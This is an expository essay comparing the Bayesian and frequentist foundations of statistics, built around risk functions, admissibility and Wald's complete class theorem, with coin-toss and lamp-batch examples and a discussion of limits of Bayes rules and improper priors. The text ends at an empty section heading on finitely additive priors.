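# Bayesian and frequentist foundations of statistics: can they be reconciled, or must one be chosen?

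## What the two schools disagree about

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data that vary by chance, as when a pollster estimates a country's opinion from the answers of a thousand people. The two main schools, Bayesian and frequentist, disagree about how to do this. Bayesians describe their uncertainty about the quantity with a probability distribution and revise it when data arrive. Frequentists assign probabilities only to repeatable events, such as the drawing of a sample, and judge a method by how often and how badly it errs over many uses.

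In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2004) wrote that the two schools had been arguing for nearly a century. They thought the dispute over methods had mostly subsided, as each side now borrows from the other, but that the philosophical issues remained open.

### The decision problem

Both schools can describe a problem in the same terms. Suppose someone tosses a coin 16 times and counts the heads, X. A *model* is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of an unknown quantity, the *parameter*, usually written θ. Here the model assumes the tosses are independent and each has the same chance θ of landing heads, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Almost all schools agree that the observations are random given the parameter, as Ritov (2025) notes in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*. They disagree about how to treat uncertainty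 about θ.

A *decision rule* is a function, fixed in advance, from possible data to an action. If the action is a guess at θ, a rule for the coin is a list of 17 guesses, one for each possible X. A *loss function* L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is when the parameter is θ. The usual choice for guesses is squared error, (a − θ)². The statistician R. R. Bahadur, whose lectures Vos (2026) reworks in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, motivated this choice with calculus. For small errors, almost any smooth loss that is zero at the right answer and positive elsewhere behaves like a multiple of squared error.

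For a given θ the loss still varies, because the data vary. Its average over repeated data is the *risk function* of the rule,

R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(X))],

where δ stands for the rule and E_θ for the average over data that arise when the parameter equals θ. The risk function is a curve with one height for each θ, and nobody knows at which θ to read it.

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Statisticians of either school have a reason to reject a dominated rule, since another rule does at least as well whatever the value of θ.

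Vos gives a short proof that no single rule has the lowest risk for every θ. In the coin example, a rule that ignores the tosses and always answers 0.5 has zero risk when θ = 0.5, so a rule with the lowest risk everywhere must also always answer 0.5. The same argument at θ = 0.3 requires it to always answer 0.3, and no rule can do both. The proof assumes only that the quantity to estimate can vary, that the loss is zero only for a correct answer, and that the same data are possible under every θ (so the coin cannot have θ exactly 0 or 1). The result therefore still holds if squared error is replaced with another loss of this kind. Requiring admissibility does not exclude the rule that always answers 0.5 either, because any rule that dominated it would also need zero risk at θ = 0.5, and no other rule has that.

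### Comparing curves and averaging them

Frequentists work with the whole curve. Since the curves of different rules cross, they usually add a requirement, such as that the highest point of the curve be as low as possible, or that the rule be correct on average for every θ.

A Bayesian adds a *prior*, a probability distribution π(θ) over the parameter before the data, and averages the curve with it. The result is the *Bayes risk*,

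r(π, δ) = ∫ R(θ, δ) π(θ) dθ.

This is a single number, so it ranks all rules. A rule that minimizes it is a *Bayes rule*. Bayes' theorem is something else, the formula that turns the prior into the *posterior*, the distribution over the parameter after the data x:

π(θ | x) = p(x | θ) π(θ) / m(x),

where p(x | θ) is the probability of the data under θ and m(x) is that probability averaged over the prior.

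The Bayesian has a second route to the same answer, which leaves the risk function out. Look at the data, compute the posterior, and take the action with the smallest expected loss under it. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 10* contain the proof that the two routes agree. Written out in full, the Bayes risk is a sum over possible data and an average over θ of L(θ, δ(x)) p(x | θ) π(θ). By Bayes' theorem the last two factors equal π(θ | x) m(x), so

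r(π, δ) = Σₓ m(x) ∫ L(θ, δ(x)) π(θ | x) dθ.

A rule can choose its action for each x separately, so the sum is smallest when every inner integral is smallest. The inner integral is the expected loss under the posterior. With squared error, setting its derivative to zero gives the posterior mean as the best guess.

This holds in ordinary cases, where the prior has a total mass of one and the averages are finite. Ritov calls it a trivial mathematical fact, but he thinks the two routes go with different attitudes. A Bayesian who minimizes Bayes risk has to consider data that could have been observed but were not, while one who starts from the posterior does not need to.

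### Neyman and Pearson, Wald, Savage

Bayesian reasoning came first. Bayes's essay was published in 1763, after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace then applied the method across the sciences, using a uniform prior to represent ignorance. According to *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), frequentist methods became dominant in the twentieth century, and Bayesian methods revived late in that century mainly because algorithms made it possible to compute posteriors in complicated models.

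In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), a founding document on the frequentist side, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, provide valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They looked instead for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and they compared the choice between these errors to a court's. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends, among other things, on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and they left the balance to the investigator. So the frequentist theory had a place for personal judgment from the start. Decades later, in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Neyman called the definition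 of "success" a subjective matter, outside mathematics.

Abraham Wald, who worked at Columbia University, saw that testing and estimation both involve choosing an action under an unknown distribution, an idea he set out in 1939. The decision problem above is essentially his. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, weakened the conditions the theory required. He published a book with the same title in 1950, which MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, treats as the culmination of this work. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts that Wald rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy of probability but used priors to prove theorems, including one showing that undominated rules are, roughly, the Bayesian ones.

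In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard J. Savage derived a personal prior from axioms about consistent preferences. According to Giocoli, Savage wanted to rebuild the traditional techniques of statistics on that basis and later admitted that he had failed. The book's theory of choice still became the standard account of rationality in economics.

### Three questions under one label

"Bayesian" and "frequentist" are labels for views on what probability means, how to judge a method, and which method to use for a given problem. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and Neyman, Wald and Savage were not all answering the same one.

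Sosa and colleagues point out that both schools accept the same mathematical axioms. They differ over whether a probability is a person's degree of belief or the relative frequency of an event in a long series. Degree of belief is the natural reading of the chance that a particular horse wins a particular race. The frequency theorist Richard von Mises, whom Neyman quotes, wrote that his theory had nothing to do with the probability of another war between Germany and Liberia. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) argues that the calculations of the Bayesian physicist E. T. Jaynes translate into frequency language if his "prior information" is read as the precise conditions of an experiment. That seems plausible for the worked cases, but the paper presents the extension to every coherent form of subjective probability as a conjecture. Neyman was more tolerant of rival theories than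 his reputation suggests. In 1937 he compared them to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each legitimate so long as its postulates are consistent.

One can hold that probability is belief and still care about error rates. Bayarri and Berger argue that something would be seriously wrong if a Bayesian's 90% intervals contained the truth only about 70% of the time. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that more and more statisticians in both camps want to evaluate procedures over repeated samples. The two schools still disagree about how much this evaluation should count once a posterior has been computed from the data.

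Neyman accepted the use of Bayes' theorem when a chance process with a known distribution produces the parameter, but he thought such cases rare. Ritov distinguishes three kinds of Bayesian. The subjective Bayesian uses a prior that expresses a belief, the formal Bayesian uses one that is customary or gives good estimates, and the model-based Bayesian uses one that describes a real mechanism, such as the way someone built a machine. Ritov doubts that the model-based Bayesian is a Bayesian at all, since every frequentist would do the same. He also argues that many successful Bayesian procedures for very large models are really frequentist, because their designers chose the priors for their error rates and could not honestly believe them.

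### Confidence and credible intervals

The difference in meaning is easiest to see in the intervals that the two schools report. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) defined a 95% confidence interval by two functions of the data, a lower and an upper limit, that enclose the parameter with probability 95% whatever the parameter's value. The frequency with which a method's intervals contain the parameter over repeated data is called its *coverage*. The limits are random but the parameter is not, so once the data give limits of 1 and 2, the parameter either lies between them or does not, and Neyman refused to say that it does with probability 95%. He compared it to the thousandth decimal of π, which was unknown to him but not random. The interval is justified because a statistician who always uses the method will be right about 95% of the time, even if every problem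 is different.

A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the parameter has a 95% probability of lying in that range, a statement Neyman refused to make about a computed confidence interval.

Suppose the coin lands tails on all 16 tosses. With a uniform prior, the posterior density is 17(1 − θ)¹⁶, and 95% of it lies below 0.162. The frequentist upper limit is the value of θ at which the chance of no heads is 5%. Solving (1 − θ)¹⁶ = 0.05 gives 0.171. The two limits are close, but the Bayesian one does not have 95% coverage for every θ. If θ is just above 0.162, the Bayesian limit is too low whenever no heads turn up, which happens about 6% of the time, so its coverage there is 94%. The frequentist method has coverage of at least 95% for every θ, but the range from 0 to 0.171 has a posterior probability of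 nearly 96% under the uniform prior, not exactly 95%.

Bayarri and Berger note that in the standard normal linear model the usual confidence intervals coincide with the credible intervals from a conventional default prior. They also examine credible intervals for the probability of heads, θ, based on 50 coin tosses, using the Jeffreys prior with a small adjustment at the ends. Coverage falls to 88.4% when θ is 0.049, but averaged over nearby values of θ it stays close to 95%. They think the average is what should matter in practice, since the user of a method meets a different θ in each problem. A stricter frequentist will want the guarantee at every θ. Averaging weakens the guarantee and requires some weighting of the values of θ, which is a step towards a prior.

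### Two guesses for sixteen tosses

The obvious estimate of the coin's θ is the observed share of heads, X/16. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, giving (X + 1)/18. This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior, so it is the Bayes rule for that prior under squared error. After 16 tails, the obvious estimate is 0 and Laplace's is 1/18, about 0.056.

Under squared error the risk of a guess is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the average guess minus the true value. Lopes (2022), in *Homework 2*, a worked solution for a graduate course, does the calculation for a general family of rules that includes both of these. The number of heads has mean 16θ and variance 16θ(1 − θ). The rule X/16 has no bias, so its risk is

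16θ(1 − θ)/16² = θ(1 − θ)/16.

Laplace's rule has variance 16θ(1 − θ)/18². Its average guess is (16θ + 1)/18, which differs from θ by (1 − 2θ)/18. Since (1 − 2θ)² = 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), the risk is

[16θ(1 − θ) + 1 − 4θ(1 − θ)]/324 = (1 + 12θ(1 − θ))/324.

Both curves are symmetric about θ = 0.5, so half of each is enough:

| θ | Risk of X/16 | Risk of (X + 1)/18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0048 |
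| 0.1 | 0.0056 | 0.0064 |
| 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0109 |
| 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0123 |

The curves cross where θ(1 − θ) = 4/33, at θ ≈ 0.141 and θ ≈ 0.859. Between those values Laplace's rule has the lower risk, and outside them X/16 does, so neither dominates the other.

Choosing between the two estimators requires something more, such as a prior. Under the uniform prior, the average risk is 1/96 for X/16 and 1/108 for Laplace's rule, so Laplace's rule is better, as it must be. But suppose that θ is the chance that a machine makes a defective part, and long experience indicates that it is below 0.1. Under a uniform prior from 0 to 0.1, the average risk is about 0.0029 for X/16 and 0.0048 for Laplace's rule, so X/16 is clearly better.

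Frequentist criteria can also be used to choose between the two rules, but they lead to different choices. Comparing highest risks favours Laplace's rule (1/81, against 1/64 for X/16), while requiring zero bias favours X/16. The Carnegie Mellon notes list avoiding an arbitrary choice of prior as an advantage of comparing highest risks. Vos attributes the lack of a best rule to scoring rules one θ at a time. He proposes replacing the single guess with a function that measures how well each θ fits the data, and there is a best such function. But reducing that function to a single number gives X/16 again (when X is neither 0 nor 16), and its risk is still lower than that of Laplace's rule for some θ and higher for others.

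So choosing between the two guesses requires some input beyond the model, the loss and the data. That input can be a prior, and the question is whether it has to be.

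## Wald's theorem that undominated methods are Bayesian

Wald's complete class theorem shows that when the parameter has finitely many possible values, every admissible (undominated) rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. A frequentist who distrusts priors but refuses to use a dominated rule therefore ends up with a rule that some Bayesian would also have chosen. A *complete class* is a set of rules such that every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. Under mild conditions, the Bayes rules form such a set. With infinitely many parameter values, the theorem needs stronger conditions and has to include limits of Bayes rules.

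### A batch of lamps

A problem with two parameter values is enough to show the geometry. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, takes up an example that Neyman, Pearson and Wald had all used. A manufacturer must decide whether to sell a batch of lamps. For simplicity, the batch is either good, with 4% of lamps defective, or bad, with 10% defective. The manufacturer tests a sample of 25 lamps and sells the batch if fewer than 3 are defective.

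The rule can go wrong in two ways. It can withhold a good batch, with probability α, or sell a bad one, with probability β. If the 25 lamps are independent draws, the binomial formula gives

α = 1 − (0.96²⁵ + 25 × 0.04 × 0.96²⁴ + 300 × 0.04² × 0.96²³) ≈ 0.077,

β = 0.9²⁵ + 25 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁴ + 300 × 0.1² × 0.9²³ ≈ 0.537.

So the rule rarely withholds a good batch, but it sells more than half of the bad ones. Other cutoffs strike a different balance:

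| Withhold the batch if the number of defectives is | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more (always) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or more | 0.6396 | 0.0718 |
| 2 or more | 0.2642 | 0.2712 |
| 3 or more | 0.0765 | 0.5371 |
| 4 or more | 0.0165 | 0.7636 |
| (never withhold) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose for now that either error has a loss of 1. The risk of a rule is then α if the batch is good and β if it is bad, so each rule can be plotted as a point with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. There are 26 possible counts of defectives and two actions for each, which makes 2²⁶ rules, about 67 million, most of them unreasonable.

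The manufacturer can also randomize. If a fair coin decides between cutoff 2 and cutoff 3, α and β are the averages of their values for the two cutoffs, 0.170 and 0.404. Coins with other biases give every other point on the line segment between the two. The set of attainable points is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its members.

Randomizing matters because some bad rules are dominated only by randomized rules. One such rule withholds the batch at 2 defectives, or at 4 or more, but sells it at 3. It has α = 0.204 and β = 0.498. None of the 67 million nonrandomized rules dominates it, but the coin toss between cutoffs 2 and 3 does, with a lower α and a lower β. Rougier (2017) illustrates the same point with a diagram of three rules in the lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory*.

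A rule is admissible if no attainable point lies below it, to its left, or both. The admissible points therefore form the lower-left boundary of the set, which here is a chain of straight segments whose corners are the 27 cutoff rules, from "always withhold" to "never withhold".

A straight line can be drawn through the corner for cutoff 3 so that the whole set lies on or above it. The segment from this corner to cutoff 2 has a slope of −1.42, and the segment to cutoff 4 has a slope of −3.78, so any slope between these two will do. Along a line of slope −2, for example, 2α + β is constant, and so is (2/3)α + (1/3)β, which is the Bayes risk for someone who thinks the batch is good with probability 2/3. Since no attainable point lies below the line, no rule has a lower Bayes risk for this person than cutoff 3. The slope of the line is minus the prior odds that the batch is good.

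### The proof for any finite number of values

Let the parameter have k possible values, θ₁ to θ_k, and let all risks be finite. A rule δ now corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space,

r = (R(θ₁, δ), …, R(θ_k, δ)).

Randomizing between two rules averages their points in every coordinate, so the set of attainable points is again convex. In their version of the argument, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026, *Bayes with No Shame*) then add every point that is at least as bad as some attainable point in all coordinates, which keeps the set convex.

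The point r* of an admissible rule lies on the boundary of the enlarged set. If it lay inside, one could lower all k coordinates a little without leaving the set, so some attainable rule would have a lower risk for every θ.

Every boundary point of a convex set has a plane through it that leaves the whole set on one side (with more than three dimensions, a hyperplane). In symbols, there are weights a₁ to a_k, not all zero, such that

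a₁r₁* + … + a_k r_k* ≤ a₁r₁ + … + a_k r_k

for every point r in the enlarged set. None of the weights is negative. To see why, raise the j-th coordinate of r* by some amount t. The new point is worse than r*, so it belongs to the enlarged set, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ a_j t.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives non-negative numbers that add up to one, so they form a prior. With these as the weights, the weighted sums are Bayes risks, and the inequality means that no rule has a lower Bayes risk than the admissible rule we started with. The admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule for this prior.

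The converse, that Bayes rules are undominated, has a shorter proof, but it needs a prior that gives every parameter value positive weight. If some rule δ′ dominated the Bayes rule δ for such a prior, its risk would be no higher for any θ and lower for at least one. Since that θ has positive weight, δ′ would have a lower Bayes risk, which is the sum of the risks weighted by the prior. This is impossible, because δ minimizes Bayes risk. The argument fails if some values have zero weight. Someone certain that a coin will land tails has no reason to prefer one of two bets that pay the same on tails, even if one pays less on heads.

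These two results leave a small gap, because the plane in the main proof can have zero weights. *Complete Class* (2018), an essay by Abram Demski on the online forum LessWrong, at first equated the admissible rules with those that are Bayes for a prior without zeros. Demski corrected it after a reader, jessicata, replied with a counterexample. Suppose someone forecasts the probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses p² on tails and (1 − p)² on heads. Forecasting p = 0 is admissible, since any other forecast does worse on tails. But it is best only for someone who gives heads zero probability.

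The stronger statement holds when there are finitely many possible data values, actions and parameter values, as with the lamps. The attainable set then has flat sides, and every admissible point has a touching plane with no zero weights. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, an earlier version of the notes, states the theorem in this form, although the short argument there does not rule out zeros. In the forecasting example, p can be any number from 0 to 1, so the boundary is a curve. At the end where p = 0, the only line that touches the curve is vertical, so one of the weights must be zero.

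### The prior behind the cutoff

The two errors of the lamp manufacturer need not cost the same. Let L₁ be the cost of withholding a good batch and L₂ the cost of selling a bad one, and let π₁ and π₂ be the prior probabilities that the batch is good or bad. After x defectives, withholding has the lower expected loss if

p(x | bad) / p(x | good) > (π₁/π₂) × (L₁/L₂).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, here 2.5ˣ × 0.9375²⁵⁻ˣ, which grows by a factor of 8/3 with each additional defective lamp. It is about 1.42 at 2 defectives and 3.78 at 3, and these values are the slopes of the two segments that meet at the corner. Birnbaum's rule is to sell at 2 defectives and withhold at 3, so it is a Bayes rule when the right side, the prior odds times the loss ratio, lies between about 1.4 and 3.8.

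If the two errors cost the same, the manufacturer acts like someone whose prior probability that the batch is good is between 59% and 79%. If selling a bad batch costs ten times as much as withholding a good one, the range is 93% to 97%. The rule alone determines only a range for the product of the prior odds and the ratio of the losses, not either one separately.

### A natural forecast that is dominated

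The theorem matters in practice because some of the rules people use are inadmissible. Polson and Zantedeschi describe one. After n tosses of a coin, of which S were heads, a forecaster gives a probability p that the next toss will land heads. The logarithmic loss is −log p if it lands heads and −log(1 − p) if it lands tails, so the loss is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.

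The obvious forecast is S/n. For any θ strictly between 0 and 1, all n tosses may land tails, which makes the forecast 0, and the next toss may then land heads, which makes the loss infinite. With 16 tosses of a fair coin the chance of this is 1 in 131,072, but any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. The forecast (S + ½)/(n + 1), which is the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior, is never 0 or 1. After 16 tails it is 1/34, and a head on the next toss then gives a loss of about 3.5. Its risk is finite for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, so it dominates S/n on that range.

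This result gives Bayes only limited support, because any forecast that stays clear of 0 and 1 has finite risk and also dominates S/n. Even always forecasting 0.5, whatever the tosses show, dominates it, with a risk of log 2, about 0.69, for every θ. The result also depends on the loss, and Polson and Zantedeschi point out that it disappears if the loss has an upper limit. In the earlier comparison under squared error, neither S/n nor Laplace's rule dominated the other.

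They use the example mainly to distinguish admissibility from another kind of consistency. If the next toss lands heads with probability S/n, the expected value of the next forecast is (S + S/n)/(n + 1), which equals S/n. A forecaster who believes the current forecast therefore expects no revision on average, yet the rule is inadmissible.

Admissible rules have been called "no-shame" strategies, after the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between guilt, which comes from breaking an external rule, and shame, which comes from falling below one's own standard. Anyone who uses a dominated rule falls short by the loss function they chose. This is a fair explanation of why admissibility appeals to both Bayesians and frequentists. But the appeal is limited, because someone who uses a dominated rule to get something other than low expected loss, such as guaranteed coverage, has not failed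 by their own standard.

### Possible worlds in the place of people

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Demski applies this idea to the complete class theorem, with possible worlds in place of people. A rule's risk at θ corresponds to one person's loss, replacing a dominated rule with one that dominates it is a Pareto improvement, and the prior gives the weights for comparing losses across worlds. In Demski's illustration, one action is worth 2 in either of two worlds, another is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No prior makes the first action best, and choosing between the other two with equal probability has an expected value of 5.5 in both worlds. The same proof applies to groups of people with different preferences, where the weights measure each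 person's influence on a joint decision.

Demski prefers this foundation to the better-known arguments in which an inconsistent person loses money through a series of bets. He argues that belief differs from willingness to bet, and that a loss in a hypothetical game is a poor reason to change a real decision. The complete class argument concerns the decision at hand, and pointing out a dominated choice helps the person who made it rather than exploiting them.

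The analogy seems sound for dominance, since a dominating rule does at least as well as the rule it dominates in whichever world is actual. The weights are harder to justify. When one person bears a loss for another's benefit, both can discuss it, but using a prior means weighing a loss that may occur against a gain in a world that may not exist.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, also starts from the decision at hand, but he thinks the only advice that deserves universal acceptance is not to choose a dominated action. His example is a farmer who has to decide whether to plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow without knowing future prices and yields. Manski regards maximizing expected utility as one reasonable way to choose among the undominated actions, but gives it no special status.

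Demski believes that the complete class theorem answers Manski's concerns almost exactly. In a sense it does, because if the problem is finite and the farmer can randomize, the choices that Manski permits are exactly those that are Bayes for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The theorem does not settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether the farmer needs to have such a prior before choosing.

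Demski also wants to derive probabilities from the theorem without assuming any. The usual version assumes p(x | θ), the probability of each observation in each world. He removes this assumption by making the worlds more detailed. For example, he splits a world in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer sometimes reads one degree into two worlds, one in which it reads zero and one in which it reads one. Each world now determines what the agent observes, so every p(x | θ) is 0 or 1, and the theorem still applies.

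This move has a larger drawback than Demski suggests. In the lamp problem there would be 52 worlds, one for each combination of a good or bad batch with a number of defectives from 0 to 25. Changing any rule's action at one count makes the manufacturer better off in one of the two worlds with that count and worse off in the other. So no rule dominates any other, and all 67 million are admissible, including the one that withholds at 2 defectives and sells at 3. Each rule has a corresponding prior, but many of these priors treat a defective lamp as a sign of a good batch. Excluding them requires the prior to agree with the binomial frequencies, which are the probabilities the derivation was meant to do without.

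Demski treats utilities in a similar way. He starts with a ranking of actions within each world and turns it into numbers using a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives utilities from consistent preferences over lotteries. Jessicata objected that lotteries already involve probabilities. Demski responds by making coin tosses part of the worlds too, so that admissibility implies one of the theorem's axioms, independence, which requires that a preference between two options survive when each is mixed with the same third option. He uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato to drop another axiom, but some utilities may then be infinite. He only sketches this part.

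Even if the sketch works, the agent must first be able to rank the actions in each world. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elliott Thornley objects that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences and so cannot show that an agent ought to have them. For example, the theorem does not cover someone who cannot rank two medical outcomes. I think this is right about the utilities, but it does not affect the argument for avoiding dominated choices.

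### Admissible rules that nobody would recommend

"Never withhold a batch" is an admissible rule for the lamp manufacturer, although it makes the test pointless. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) bases its objection on cases like this. He calls a rule a local optimum if it cannot improve for one θ without getting worse for another. In his view, the theorem shows that every local optimum is Bayesian but does not help anyone find a good one. He would rather have a rule that is close to the best than one that is locally optimal but far from the best.

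The lamp example supports Steinhardt's point. If the two errors are equally serious and good and bad batches are equally common, the dominated rule that sells at 3 defectives and withholds at 2 is wrong 35% of the time, while "never withhold" is wrong 50% of the time. The best rule, cutoff 2, is wrong 27% of the time. Steinhardt adds that frequentist criteria such as minimax do select a specific rule, and that when this rule is Bayes for some prior, the prior was found by using the frequentist criterion.

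Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, replied in the comments. He sees Bayesianism as a background theory that should explain why any successful method works, including a frequentist one, rather than as a set of tools. He admitted that the complete class theorem was the argument for Bayesianism he understood least. Still, he thought that if every optimal rule is Bayesian, something is wrong with the rules that are not. He could imagine the Bayesian rule's advantage being "unfair", like that of a plan nobody could have found, such as buying the winning lottery ticket. But the rules in the theorem are functions from observations to actions, and he did not think Steinhardt had shown that the better ones could not be found.

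Whether a better rule can be found depends on the problem. The lamp manufacturer can improve on the rule with a gap at 3 by trying a few cutoffs. In a large model, a rule may be clearly inadmissible even though nobody knows which rule dominates it. Rougier warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. A statistician can therefore keep using an inadmissible rule without being unreasonable, though the 2017 notes advise against making this argument to a client. Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason to look for a better rule, but it does not answer Steinhardt's complaint that the theorem does not show which admissible rule to use.

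In some problems admissibility excludes no rules. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a government deciding whether to adopt a policy on the basis of trials in other countries. The trials are informative, but countries differ, so even unlimited data from abroad might not reveal whether the policy would help or harm at home. They prove that in this situation, if the estimates are normally distributed, every rule is admissible, including one that adopts the policy only if the trials went badly.

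Suppose that some rule d′ dominated a rule d. Some true effects abroad are compatible with both a benefit and a harm at home. For any such effect, d′ must adopt the policy at least as often as d does if the policy helps at home, and at most as often if it harms. The data have the same distribution in either case, so the two rules must adopt the policy equally often on average. This holds for a whole range of effects abroad, and with normal data two rules that agree on average over such a range are identical for practically all data. So d′ does not dominate d.

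Requiring a rule to be Bayesian rules nothing out here either, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the effect at home is either +1 or −1, and the data have the same distribution in both cases. Under a prior that gives each case a probability of one half, every rule has an expected gain of zero, so every rule is Bayes for that prior.

### Whose prior is it?

The statistician George Barnard concluded from Wald's work that even people who do not believe in prior distributions should behave as if there were one. Ritov, who quotes him, accepts the mathematics but rejects this conclusion, because the proof constructs the prior from the loss function and the rule the statistician has already chosen, not from the statistician's view of the world. In his opinion, the theorem implies only that a computer program restricted to Bayesian procedures could solve most statistical problems.

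Jessicata similarly told Demski that an outcome can be optimal for some set of weights without anyone having used those weights to reach it, and that the weights may be a rationalization after the fact. Demski largely agreed.

Wald's theorem covers one decision problem at a time, so behaviour may fit a different prior in each. This is a problem for the Bayesian reply that a prior's origin does not matter as long as the behaviour fits one. Suppose the lamp manufacturer withholds a batch whenever at least 12% of the sample is defective. With a sample of 25, the cutoff is 3 defectives, and the prior odds times the loss ratio must lie between 1.4 and 3.8. With a sample of 250, the cutoff is 30, and the range is about 220,000 to 590,000. Both rules are admissible. But a manufacturer selling the same lamps at the same costs could not hold both priors, because the prior probability that a batch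 is good does not depend on how many lamps it tests.

Polson and Zantedeschi state that a sequence of rules can be admissible at every sample size without being Bayes for any single prior. Ritov sees the same thing in ordinary practice, where statisticians estimate different features of one unknown distribution in ways that correspond to different priors. This is a problem for a Bayesian whose prior is meant to express a belief, because there is only one unknown distribution to have beliefs about, but a frequentist has no reason to mind. Requiring a single prior across problems means requiring decisions to be consistent with each other, which admissibility in each problem separately does not guarantee.

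## Infinitely many parameter values and Stein's paradox

The lamp manufacturer's batch had only two possible defect rates. Most quantities people estimate, such as a length or an average income, can take infinitely many values. In that case, a rule can be admissible without being Bayes for any prior. The standard example is the sample mean.

### An admissible rule with no prior behind it

Suppose X comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, which can be any real number. (With several observations, X is the sample mean, measured in units of its standard error.) We want to estimate θ with squared error as the loss. The obvious estimate is X itself, which has risk 1 for every θ.

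No prior probability distribution makes the estimate x the Bayes rule. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) uses a standard formula for the posterior mean in this problem, x + m′(x)/m(x), where m is the density of the data averaged over the prior and m′ is its slope. If the posterior mean equals x for every x, the slope is zero everywhere, so m is constant along the whole line. This is impossible for a probability density because the area under it would be infinite.

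Yet no rule dominates X. The statistician Colin Blyth proved this in 1951 by comparing X with the Bayes rules for increasingly wide priors. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes rule is τ²/(τ² + 1) times X, and its Bayes risk is τ²/(τ² + 1). The Bayes risk of X is 1, so under this prior no rule can have a Bayes risk more than 1/(τ² + 1) below that of X.

Now suppose some rule dominated X. Risk functions are continuous here, so if the rule has lower risk at one θ, it also has lower risk on a small interval around it. Suppose the improvement is at least 0.1 on an interval of length 1 near zero. With τ = 100, the prior probability of that interval is about 0.004, so the average improvement is at least about 0.0004. But no rule can improve on X by more than 1/10,001, about 0.0001, on average under this prior, which is a contradiction. A smaller improvement, or one on a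 shorter interval, only requires a larger τ, because the lower bound on the average improvement shrinks in proportion to 1/τ and the upper bound in proportion to 1/τ².

In the finite proof, the prior comes from dividing a set of weights by their sum. The weights that fit X are equal along the whole line, so their sum is infinite and dividing by it does not give a prior.

The difficulty comes from the unbounded line more than from the number of values. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove that if θ lies in a closed, bounded interval and every risk function is continuous, every admissible rule is again Bayes. The result can fail if even one endpoint is missing. In a coin version of one of their examples, the chance of heads can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and someone has to guess it from one toss. "Always guess 0" is admissible,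 since any other rule does worse when the chance of heads is small enough. It is not Bayes, because every prior on the positive numbers has a positive posterior mean.

### Limits of Bayes rules and improper priors

Wald himself fixed this by including limits of Bayes rules. As τ grows, τ²/(τ² + 1) times X approaches X, so X is a limit of Bayes rules. Wald, Lucien Le Cam and Lawrence Brown proved versions of the general result that, under certain conditions on the model and the loss, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules.

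For a single mean, the difference hardly matters in practice, since someone with τ = 100 guesses 0.9999 times X. But no belief about θ corresponds to the limit itself, because as the priors spread out, the probability of every bounded interval goes to zero. The converse also fails, because some limits of Bayes rules are neither admissible nor Bayes. The conditions exclude many problems in which the unknown is a whole curve or distribution.

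A second way to recover X is to apply Bayes' theorem to a "prior" with the same density at every point of the line. This prior is improper because its total mass is infinite, but the formula still gives a normal posterior with mean x and variance 1. X is therefore a generalized Bayes rule. For suitable losses and a large family of models that includes the normal with known variance, every admissible estimator is generalized Bayes.

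An improper prior gives no probabilities before the data arrive, so nobody can bet on it or average a risk function with it in the usual way. It can also lead to a dominated rule. Duanmu and Roy give the example of estimating the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution whose mean is also unknown, with loss r − log r − 1, where r is the estimated variance divided by the true one. Two improper priors are common, with densities proportional to 1/σ and 1/σ² (the Jeffreys prior). Both generalized Bayes rules estimate the variance from the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, but the first divides the sum by n − 1 and the second by n. With five observations, the risk is 0.270 for the first rule and 0.294 for the second, whatever the true mean and standard deviation, so a Bayesian who chose the Jeffreys prior to express ignorance would be using a dominated rule.

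### Finitely additive priors

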